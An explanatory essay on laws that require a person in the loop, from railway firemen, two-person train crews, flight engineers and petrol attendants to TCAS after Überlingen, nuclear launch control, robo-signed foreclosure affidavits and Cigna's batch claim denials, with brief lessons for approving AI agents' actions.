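A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive it and a fireman to feed the fire and watch the water in the boiler. Diesel locomotives, which American railways began to adopt widely in the 1930s, have no fire to feed. The firemen's union saw the threat to its members' jobs early, and in 1937 it won a national agreement that put a fireman on most diesels. He kept a lookout on the left side of the track, checked the engines and learned to drive, since railways chose their engineers from the firemen.

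State "full-crew" laws also protected the fireman's job. Arkansas's 1907 law required six people on freight trains of 25 or more cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. It exempted railways with less than 50 miles of line. Even if the union had agreed to give up the fireman, a larger railway would still have needed the legislature to change the law.

In 1959 the American railways announced that they wanted to end the fireman's post in freight and yard service. They called it featherbedding, which means paying people for work that no longer exists. By then a Canadian royal commission had concluded that the Canadian Pacific Railway did not need firemen on its freight and yard diesels, and the company had begun to phase them out. An American presidential commission came to a similar view in 1962, but the unions rejected it. In August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to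 avert a national strike, which it had never done before in peacetime.

About 32,000 firemen's jobs were at stake. That November the arbitrators let the railways eliminate up to 90% of them. But firemen with long service kept their right to work, so many of the jobs disappeared only when the men who held them left.

The award did not override the state laws, so the railways campaigned against them separately. Voters sided with the railways in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. In Arkansas the railways sued, and a federal trial court agreed that the full-crew laws had no substantial effect on safety. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, because the evidence conflicted and weighing it was the legislature's job. In 1972 the railways and the union agreed to let the remaining posts lapse through retirement and promotion.

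The fireman therefore stayed on some diesels for 35 years after the 1937 agreement. A railway could not easily avoid the rule, because its track ran through the state and anyone could see whether a fireman was in the cab. But its customers could switch to lorries, and the railways' share of American intercity freight fell from about two-thirds in 1947 to less than half by 1960. New roads and strict regulation of railway prices probably contributed more to this fall than firemen's wages did, but the lost business left the railways with less money to pay for people they didn't need.

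### The second person on a freight train

Train crews kept shrinking after the firemen left. The average fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives the train, and the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Until 2024, no federal regulation set a minimum crew size.

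Regulators took up the question of crew size after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019. A federal court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. The FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) then set a minimum of two, with exceptions.

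The exceptions depend on the railway's size and what it carries. Smaller railways can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They can also start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railways need the FRA's approval, as does any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew. To get it, they must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

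An inspector can check compliance by counting the crew. But the court noted that the rule does not seem to require both people to be in the leading cab, so the inspector learns little from the count about whether they are checking each other's work.

#### What each side could show

The FRA cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. It also said that some freight trains were nearly three miles long, and that the automatic braking system on many lines sometimes failed and left eight of the conductor's safety functions undone. About 13,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and more than 98.5% of the comments supported it. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

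Stories like this show that a second person can save a life, but not how often that happens. The accident figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the largest railways already ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so much of the rise in human error must have happened with a second person on board. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had not linked the rise to crew size or named a single accident caused by having one person instead of two. In 2019 the FRA itself had blamed the Lac-Mégantic disaster on a crew member's failure to follow the rules. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have run safely and that no substantial data show a need for the second person.

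The railways, however, could not show that one person was as safe as two. The FRA had treated the lack of data as a reason not to regulate in 2019, but in 2024, with much the same lack of data, it required the railways to prove their case. The court accepted this, reasoning that a safety regulator does not have to wait until there have been enough crashes for the statistics to be conclusive.

#### Two ways to count the cost

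The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, nearly all of it for paperwork. It included no wage costs because the largest railways already employed two people per train. The railways replied that the biggest cost was the savings they would lose by not cutting crews to one.

The choice between these methods could determine whether the rule is worthwhile. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By the FRA's count, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one death every 20 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the railways would otherwise have removed 10,000 conductors who cost $100,000 a year each. The rule would then cost $1 billion a year, and to break even it would have to prevent more than 75 deaths annually, or somewhat fewer deaths and a great deal of damage.

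The court called the lost savings speculative because a railway can still apply to run trains with one person. The railways say the standard for approval is almost impossible to meet. The First Coast Railroad's request to run one-person trains is one test of that claim. The FRA sought comments on the request in April, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

#### The rule in late 2026

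The rule is in force, and the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. Congress may make it harder to remove by writing a two-person mandate into statute. A later administration could withdraw a regulation by itself, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute. In May a House committee voted 54–11 to add a rail safety measure that includes the mandate to a large transport bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) then approved the whole bill 62–2. BillTrack50's *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) recorded no vote by the full House as of late July.

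Railways and other businesses say the safety measure, which goes well beyond crew size, would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Donald Trump's first administration withdrew the crew-size proposal in 2019, but his second defended the final rule in court. Bloomberg Law reports that Trump backed the bill while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. Between 2019 and 2026, the politics changed much more than the evidence on safety.

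Union members also notice at once when an employer breaks a staffing rule, which a regulator may not. On 8 November 2026 managers at the Wheeling & Lake Erie Railway, a regional line in Ohio and neighbouring states, ran trains themselves although union crews were available. About 140 engineers and conductors walked out three days later. After nine hours the company agreed in writing to stop the practice and to pay the workers who had lost assignments, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (2026), which openly sides with the strikers. Workers at the railway had struck over the same practice in 2013, when a manager drove a train 23 miles without a conductor.

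Each of those workers lost a day's pay when a manager took their place on the train. But an employee who approves an AI agent's orders among other duties loses nothing when the firm lets some orders skip approval, and may be glad to have fewer to approve.

### How the flight engineer's post ended

The flight engineer sat behind the two pilots of a large airliner and managed its fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. From 1948, American rules required one on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds. Douglas avoided the rule by keeping the first version of its DC-9 just below the limit. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which allowed an aircraft to fly with a crew of two if its maker showed that two could handle the work.

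Union contracts could still require a third person in the cockpit. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third crew member on new jets, and some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people although the regulator had approved it for two. The union argued that a third person would help spot other aircraft, which collision-avoidance equipment later did. A third seat also meant thousands of jobs for the union's members.

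In early 1981, the union threatened to stop work over crew size on the next generation of airliners. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. The task force reported in July that two pilots could safely fly the new aircraft and that safety did not justify adding a third person. Automation had taken over much of the work at the engineer's panel. Airlines had also flown two-person jets for more than 15 years, and the task force found no evidence in the accident records that three-person crews were safer.

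Boeing had already built some of its 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it converted them to two-pilot cockpits before delivery. One airline, Ansett in Australia, still took 767s with an engineer's seat because of an agreement with its unions. Elsewhere the job lasted until airlines replaced their older aircraft, so they rarely had to dismiss an engineer from a cockpit designed for three. Fatal accidents became rarer over the same decades. Many other improvements contributed, but it is hard to argue that removing the engineer did serious harm.

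### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers and airlines have since asked whether the second pilot could also be removed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two versions of the idea. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would be on board, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, so an airline that now carries three pilots on a long flight could carry two. In "single-pilot operations", only one pilot would be on board. EASA gives advances in automation and the industry's needs as the reasons for the research.

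The results came out in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre could not show that even the milder version would be as safe as normal flying. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately reduce: the pilot might become incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and nobody would be there to cross-check the pilot's actions.

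This finding is narrower than some headlines suggest, because the study took today's cockpit design as its reference (AIN, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, 2025). It does not rule out single-pilot flight in a different cockpit. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider once manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpits" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide an autonomous backup.

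That list shows why the second pilot is harder to replace than the flight engineer. Much of the engineer's work was running systems that a computer could run instead, so the engineer's position was roughly that of a telephone operator. The second pilot notices the first pilot's mistakes and can take over. A machine that replaced the second pilot would need to judge whether the first was still fit to fly and, if not, land the aircraft.

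Pilots' unions welcomed the decision, and they have jobs to protect, as they did in 1981. But the safety argument for two pilots does not depend on the unions. If a pilot collapses at the controls, nobody is left to fly the aircraft unless there is a second pilot.

### Who pumps the petrol

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949. By the usual account, a station owner named Irving Reingold had let drivers fill their own tanks at 18.9 cents a gallon while nearby stations charged 21.9, and his rivals asked the legislature to stop him. The official reason was the risk of fire. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951, and its legislators later listed many justifications, including slippery ground in wet weather, the needs of disabled drivers and the loss of jobs.

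Many drivers in the other 48 states eventually pumped their own petrol, and stations there did not become notably dangerous. The argument that self-service would cause fires looked weaker every year, yet both bans survived for more than 70 years.

One reason is that the attendant costs each driver very little. Suppose an attendant earns $16 an hour and serves 20 cars an hour, each of which takes 12 gallons. The wage adds about 7 cents a gallon, or half that if the station is twice as busy. Most economists' estimates of the bans' effect on prices are similar, at a few cents a gallon. Drivers can't see this cost in the posted price, because taxes differ between states by much more. New Jersey's petrol was among the cheapest in the country for years, mainly because the state taxed it at only 14.5 cents a gallon until 2016.

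The effect on jobs is clearer. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) used census records of American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. Drivers did the attendants' work themselves, without pay.

Stations cannot easily avoid a ban of this kind, because anyone driving past can see a customer holding the nozzle. The ban also binds all the rivals a customer is likely to use, much as a market-wide halt binds every stock exchange. A driver near the state line could fill up in Pennsylvania, but saving 4 cents a gallon on a 12-gallon tank comes to 48 cents, which hardly pays for the trip.

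Station owners wanted New Jersey's 1949 ban on self-service petrol to keep out a cheaper competitor, but by 2022 their trade association was asking to end it because its members struggled to hire attendants. By then drivers were protecting the ban. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73% of New Jersey residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. The legislature kept the ban, which remains in force today.

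Oregon lifted its ban on self-service petrol in stages. From 2018 it let drivers in thinly populated counties serve themselves at any hour, and it suspended the ban elsewhere during the pandemic and some heatwaves and wildfires. Legislators then had evidence from their own state that self-service was manageable, at a time when stations were short of staff. Oregon ended the statewide ban in August 2023.

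It did not end the attendant's job, though. In the 16 more populous counties, stations can offer self-service at no more than half of their pumps and must charge the same price at all of them. Drivers there can save time but not money by serving themselves, so the law removes much of their reason to avoid the attended pumps.

### Which rules improved safety

Defenders of a rule nearly always say that it improves safety, so it is hard to tell whether the rule lasted because it worked or because someone defended it. The most useful evidence comes from places that had already operated without the person the rule requires.

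| Post | Experience without the person | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fireman on a diesel | Canadian Pacific, after 1958 | Arbitrators and voters ended most of the requirements |
| Flight engineer | Two-pilot jets, from the 1960s | Airlines dropped the post on new aircraft |
| Pump attendant | 48 states, then rural Oregon | Oregon relaxed its ban and New Jersey kept its own |
| Second train crew member | Some smaller American railways | The FRA introduced a rule in 2024 |
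| Second airline pilot | None on large airliners | EASA paused work on relaxing the rule |

By this standard, the fireman on a diesel and the pump attendant kept their jobs mostly because people wanted them to, so neither rule is a good example of safety requiring a person. The pump rule still gives New Jersey's drivers a service they like for a few cents a gallon, and the diesel rule gave firemen time to retire or find other work.

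Of these posts, the second pilot's has the strongest safety case, because the second pilot's contribution is easy to identify and nobody has yet built a substitute. Unions also defend the post, so the rule's survival can't show how much safety accounts for it. The case for a second person on a freight train falls between those for the second pilot and the petrol pump attendant. There are believable accounts of conductors preventing deaths, but no reliable estimate of how many, and political support for the rule has been stronger than the evidence for it.

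When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. The 1981 task force asked whether a third person made flying safer, and accepted the removal of the flight engineer after finding no sign that one did. EASA asked whether one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two, and kept the second pilot because nobody could show this. The flight engineer might have lasted much longer if the task force had required proof that two people were as safe as three in aircraft that had not yet entered passenger service.

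A rule that demands such proof can also prevent anyone from collecting it. Airlines cannot build up a safety record with one pilot at the controls while regulators forbid it, and simulators can supply only part of the evidence. The FRA's rule does allow evidence to accumulate, because the railways it approves for one-person trains must send it safety data every year. A law requiring people to approve AI agents' actions could have firms collect evidence with less risk, by recording what each approver stops and whether an automated check would have stopped it too. The approver would stay in place during the comparison, whereas testing one-person trains means removing a crew member.

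## Aircraft collision avoidance and nuclear launch: two opposite rules

Airliners must still carry two pilots, but since 2003 international rules have required those pilots to disregard an air traffic controller who contradicts the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. By contrast, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have promised that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both cases, an alarm may leave only seconds or minutes to respond. The rules differ mainly because a mistaken climb does very little harm, while a mistaken launch could kill millions of people.

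### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart by giving each crew a height and a route. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when that fails. It works without the controller, in steps that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes in its introduction to the system:

1. Each aircraft's TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude. It divides the distance to each one by the closing speed to estimate the time left before they are closest.
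2. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that moment, depending on altitude, TCAS alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre yet.
3. Between 15 and 35 seconds before it, the first TCAS to identify a threat models a climb and a descent. It generally picks whichever leaves more vertical distance, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can.
4. It sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction. The second TCAS chooses within that restriction, and both keep sending their choices every second.
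5. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher address number reverses its choice.

Each crew then hears a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb", and sees the required rate on an instrument. TCAS assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds, or two and a half if the advisory changes.

A controller would be too slow to usefully approve this exchange. In the collision described below, the controller needed almost eight seconds to say one instruction. The agreement is also unusually easy to automate, because the aircraft have to settle little more than whether each goes up or down. Two purchasing agents negotiating a contract have far more to agree on, and no standard message covers it all.

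### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet, over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

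| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
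| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when the advisory to climb came. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call seemed to confirm this. It also placed the Boeing on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left, and at 36,000 feet, when it had already descended about 400 feet. The controller's radar updated only every 12 seconds and did not yet show the descent.

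The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance that night had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead but could not reach Zurich by phone.

The controller's plan would probably have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The plan coordinated between the two TCAS units would probably have worked too. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

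TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but not when two aircraft were descending almost together. Engineers later changed this logic in version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, so that TCAS works better when one pilot does the opposite of what it advises.

### The rule that followed

The Tupolev's manual forbade manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. International guidance was just as muddled. In its 1997 training objectives, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it, but its operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's judgement. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of the training objectives in a letter after the accident.

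In January 2001, before the Überlingen accident, two wide-bodied airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller contradicted TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against its advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) cites the investigation of that near-collision as the reason for strengthening the rules, and notes that the Überlingen accident had the same features.

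The new wording, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), requires pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) to "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an RA. Law (2003), who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, identifies this as Amendment 12 to the procedures. A separate amendment, which applied from 27 November 2003, made airlines put collision-avoidance instructions and training requirements in their operations manuals.

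Any clear order of priority would have been better than none, but there were good reasons to put TCAS first. TCAS coordinates with the other aircraft, while the controller does not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar is slower and less accurate than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

The rule still leaves the pilot some discretion. A pilot may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about the ground, wind shear or a stall take precedence. Another clause preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in avoiding a collision. The BFU had criticised an earlier version of that clause because a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS does.

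### What pilots still do

In most aircraft, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. The crew tells the controller about any deviation from instructions and returns to the assigned height once the danger has passed. Until then, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The rule suspends the controller's authority over that path for less than a minute at a time and does not change the rest of the job.

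Pilots do not carry out the manoeuvre very reliably. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) reports radar measurements showing that eight seconds after a first advisory, only 38% or 55% of pilots were following it correctly, depending on the method of measurement. After 12 seconds the figure was about 55% by either method. The others had responded too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Some of these errors were probably harmless, but EUROCONTROL considers the pilot's response the single most important influence on how well TCAS works.

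Airbus has automated this step. With the autopilot engaged, its system flies the advised manoeuvre while the crew monitors it, which moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. All A350s and A380s have the feature, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in service were using it.

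TCAS makes flying safer even with imperfect pilots. A 2002 European study estimated that it cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about five. The estimate comes from models rather than accident counts, and those models include a few collisions that TCAS itself would cause.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not the flare of rocket engines.

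Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The first reason drew on knowledge of how wars start, which the warning software did not have. A programmer could have written a rule to discount small attacks or wait for radar, but only after anticipating this kind of failure.

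The incident is good evidence that a person can catch an error that a warning system misses. It is weaker evidence for the common claim that Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything, and the officers and politicians above him might also have doubted the warning. Much of the story depends on his own recollection. He also said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even, so another officer might have passed it on.

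### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That year, it made a similar commitment with Britain and France in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

China made its commitment on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than the earlier promises because it does not mention the information that leads to the decision. A leader could make the final choice after software had detected the attack, judged it genuine and ranked the possible responses. That leader would be much like the bicycle buyer who knows only what the agent reports.

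A US defence law of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Russia had not joined the other four powers in their promises.

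The 2022 and 2024 commitments are political statements, not treaties, and a later government can drop them. The American law carries more weight within the United States, but Congress can change it and no other country can enforce it.

Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but neither can show whether a command system waits for a person to approve a launch. A country that let inspectors examine its software would help an enemy attack it, and could change the software after the inspectors left.

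### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, and it entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the military command failed, a small crew in a deep bunker gained authority to launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

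The designers also considered a fully automatic version with no crew, but by these accounts the Soviet leadership rejected it. So a state with a strong reason to remove people from the launch decision still kept them at the last step. But the crew could easily have become a formality, because they would have had no superior to ask and little information beyond what the sensors gave them.

Perimeter may also have made a hasty decision less likely. A leader who is confident of retaliation after an attack has less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. Britain gets some of the same benefit without sensors. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

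The West learned about Perimeter only after the Cold War, and accounts still disagree about how automatic it was. Discovering whether a program waits for a human decision would be at least as hard as discovering whether a bunker had a crew.

### Why the two rules differ

Suppose an alarm has probability p of being real. Let B be the harm that acting at once would prevent, compared with waiting for a person to check, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better when

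p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

For an airliner, C is small. Responding to an advisory typically moves the plane 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude. False alarms are common, but if each response costs $1,000 in fuel and disruption and a collision costs $1 billion, pilots should obey even if only one advisory in a million prevents a collision.

For a nuclear launch, C could be millions of lives, and no one can recall a launched ballistic missile. B is also smaller than it first appears, because launching does not stop the missiles already on their way. It mainly saves weapons that would be destroyed on the ground, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate without them. If B were a tenth of C, a launch would make sense only if the alarm were more than 91% likely to be real. Petrov's estimate of even odds falls far short of that. Money and lives are crude measures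 here, but the gap between the two cases is so wide that better measures would not close it.

| | Collision avoidance | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 15 to 35 seconds | Up to about 30 minutes for a missile from another continent, less from a nearby submarine |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | A few hundred feet of height | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Cost of acting late | A collision | Loss of some weapons, though submarines can still retaliate |
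| Does a rival gain by going faster? | No, both aircraft want to miss each other | Possibly, if it could destroy the other side's weapons or leaders first |
| What the person knows that the machines don't | Usually nothing useful in the time available | Politics, context and reasons to doubt the sensors |

These two cases are the reverse of what we would expect if competition decided whether a person stays. Airlines do not compete on how fast their planes avoid each other, but aviation took the controller out of the decision because that was safer. Nuclear rivals have a reason to decide faster, but they have kept a person in the decision. One explanation is that a state, unlike most firms that remove an approver, would bear an enormous share of the loss from a mistaken launch, since its enemy would probably retaliate. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, because few of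 them would give a machine the power to start a war.

AI agents will face both kinds of decision. Two delivery drones about to collide should agree between themselves how to avoid each other. If agents are about to make a large, irreversible payment and the seller will hold the price until tomorrow, a person can check it first and almost nothing is lost by waiting. The hard cases are those where a mistake is expensive and a rival will take the deal within seconds. Neither aviation nor nuclear policy offers a tested rule for these.

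### Are the nuclear promises worth anything?

Critics object that these promises are untested and unverifiable. No government has yet had to keep its promise in a crisis while believing that an AI system would decide faster and better than its own officers. A state could also cheat without removing anyone, by giving a person 30 seconds to confirm a recommendation they cannot check.

The usual reply is that the promises do not depend much on trust. A state that automates its launch decision itself bears the risk of a false alarm, so it has little reason to cheat. A public commitment can also affect what the armed forces buy and how they train, and it gives an officer or engineer grounds to object to a system that breaks it. The Soviet Union chose to keep a crew in the bunker without such a promise, which suggests that self-interest can be enough to keep people in the launch decision.

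This reply is convincing while each side expects to be able to retaliate after an attack. It is less convincing if new weapons or better tracking of submarines put that ability in doubt, because B would then rise, and so would the temptation to act on a warning. The statements alone would probably not restrain a frightened government. Submarines that are hard to find and warning systems that give leaders more time do more to keep a person in the decision.

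## Laws that require a person to sign or decide

Most people whose signatures the law requires have much less reason to think hard before signing than a leader who has to approve a nuclear launch. American banks often need a sworn statement to take a borrower's home, and in many states a health insurer needs a doctor's review to refuse a claim on medical grounds. A company can satisfy signature rules like these even if the signer examines nothing. In both industries, employees ended up signing off on thousands of documents or claims a month.

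### Foreclosure affidavits at GMAC

In roughly half of American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on (take and sell) the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender often asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that nobody can seriously dispute the facts. To prove those facts, it submits an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. No employee remembers each customer's payments, so the signer has to gain that knowledge by checking the lender's records. A notary, an official who witnesses signatures, then certifies that the signer appeared in person and swore to the statement.

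Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which collected payments and handled foreclosures on home loans. He described his routine under oath in the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits, and his team of 14 printed them and stamped his name on them. Stephan compared the amounts owed with GMAC's computer records and looked at the borrower's name. He did not read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, although he swore that they were. His staff took the signed affidavits to a notary without him.

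He put his workload at 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and accepted that it might have been 10,000 a month in late 2009. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each. He testified that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but 400 documents at five minutes each would take 33 hours. Some of the documents were deeds and other papers that he may have signed faster. He also said he was following GMAC's procedures, so this was how the company meant the job to work.

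Nobody could tell from the affidavit that Stephan hadn't read it. The practice came out because Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working without pay, was defending Nicolle Bradbury when the mortgage company Fannie Mae tried to foreclose on her home in Maine. Cox came across several documents with Stephan's signature and decided to question him, according to the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer*. GMAC later halted foreclosures in 23 states. Employees of other banks had given similar testimony. One at Chase said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

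The court in Maine found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay the legal costs of proving this. The court dismissed the case but left Fannie Mae free to sue again. The state's highest court upheld the decision not to hold GMAC in contempt (Justia, *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*). Levy dissented, arguing that the lower court should have held a hearing first because the same misconduct might have affected many other cases (*Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*). One borrower's legal bill is a small expense for a company that signs thousands of affidavits a month, especially when few borrowers have a lawyer who might question them.

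### New York makes the lawyers answer for it

In October 2010, New York's courts began requiring the bank's lawyer in a foreclosure case to affirm that they had taken reasonable steps to verify the papers, including asking the bank whether someone had actually reviewed them. The New York State Unified Court System's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2011) shows that new residential foreclosure cases then fell from an average of 3,500 a month to 775, and in Westchester County from about 200 to 30.

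Some of that fall probably came from banks that had paused foreclosures anyway. But the court system's *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2013) concluded that the banks had trouble meeting the requirement, which suggests that many lawyers were unwilling to sign without checking. A lawyer who makes a false affirmation can lose the right to practise, while Stephan had risked much less, at least until he was questioned.

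The rule also left a gap, because the lawyer in a new case had to provide the affirmation only when asking for a judge to take up the case. A bank could therefore file a case and stop there. Courts in New York City found more than 7,500 of these stalled cases, which became known as the "shadow inventory". The homeowners faced foreclosure but could not get the settlement conference they were entitled to under state law. From 30 August 2013, a new law closed the gap by requiring the lawyer to provide a certificate at the start of the case.

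Filings had already recovered by then. The courts expected about 44,000 new cases in 2013, more than in the previous two years combined, and the Brooklyn Eagle's *Courts see foreclosure filings rise even with new stringent requirements* (2014) reports a similar estimate for 2014. Banks may have learned to check their papers, or their lawyers may have grown comfortable signing, but we can't tell which from the number of filings.

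GMAC's parent company and four other large mortgage firms settled with the federal government and most states in 2012. They agreed to provide $20 billion in relief to borrowers and $5 billion in cash, according to the Department of Justice. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2012) also required people signing affidavits to review the evidence themselves and sign by hand. The companies had to employ enough people, give them reasonable time, and avoid paying them by volume.

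Only some of these terms would have changed Stephan's work, because his pay did not depend on volume and he apparently signed by hand already. He lacked time, and the settlement did not define how much was reasonable. Later that year, according to the National Notary Association (2012), all five firms reported that their affidavits now rested on personal knowledge. This was the firms' own account, and their sworn statements had recently proved unreliable.

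### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. One doctor refused 121,000. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna's PXDX system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds for paying for it. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

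The savings came partly from avoiding the review. Having a nurse and a doctor review a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. In 2014, the company estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost $65 on each denial. The rule requiring a doctor had therefore protected these patients mainly by making their claims expensive to refuse, and batch signing removed that protection.

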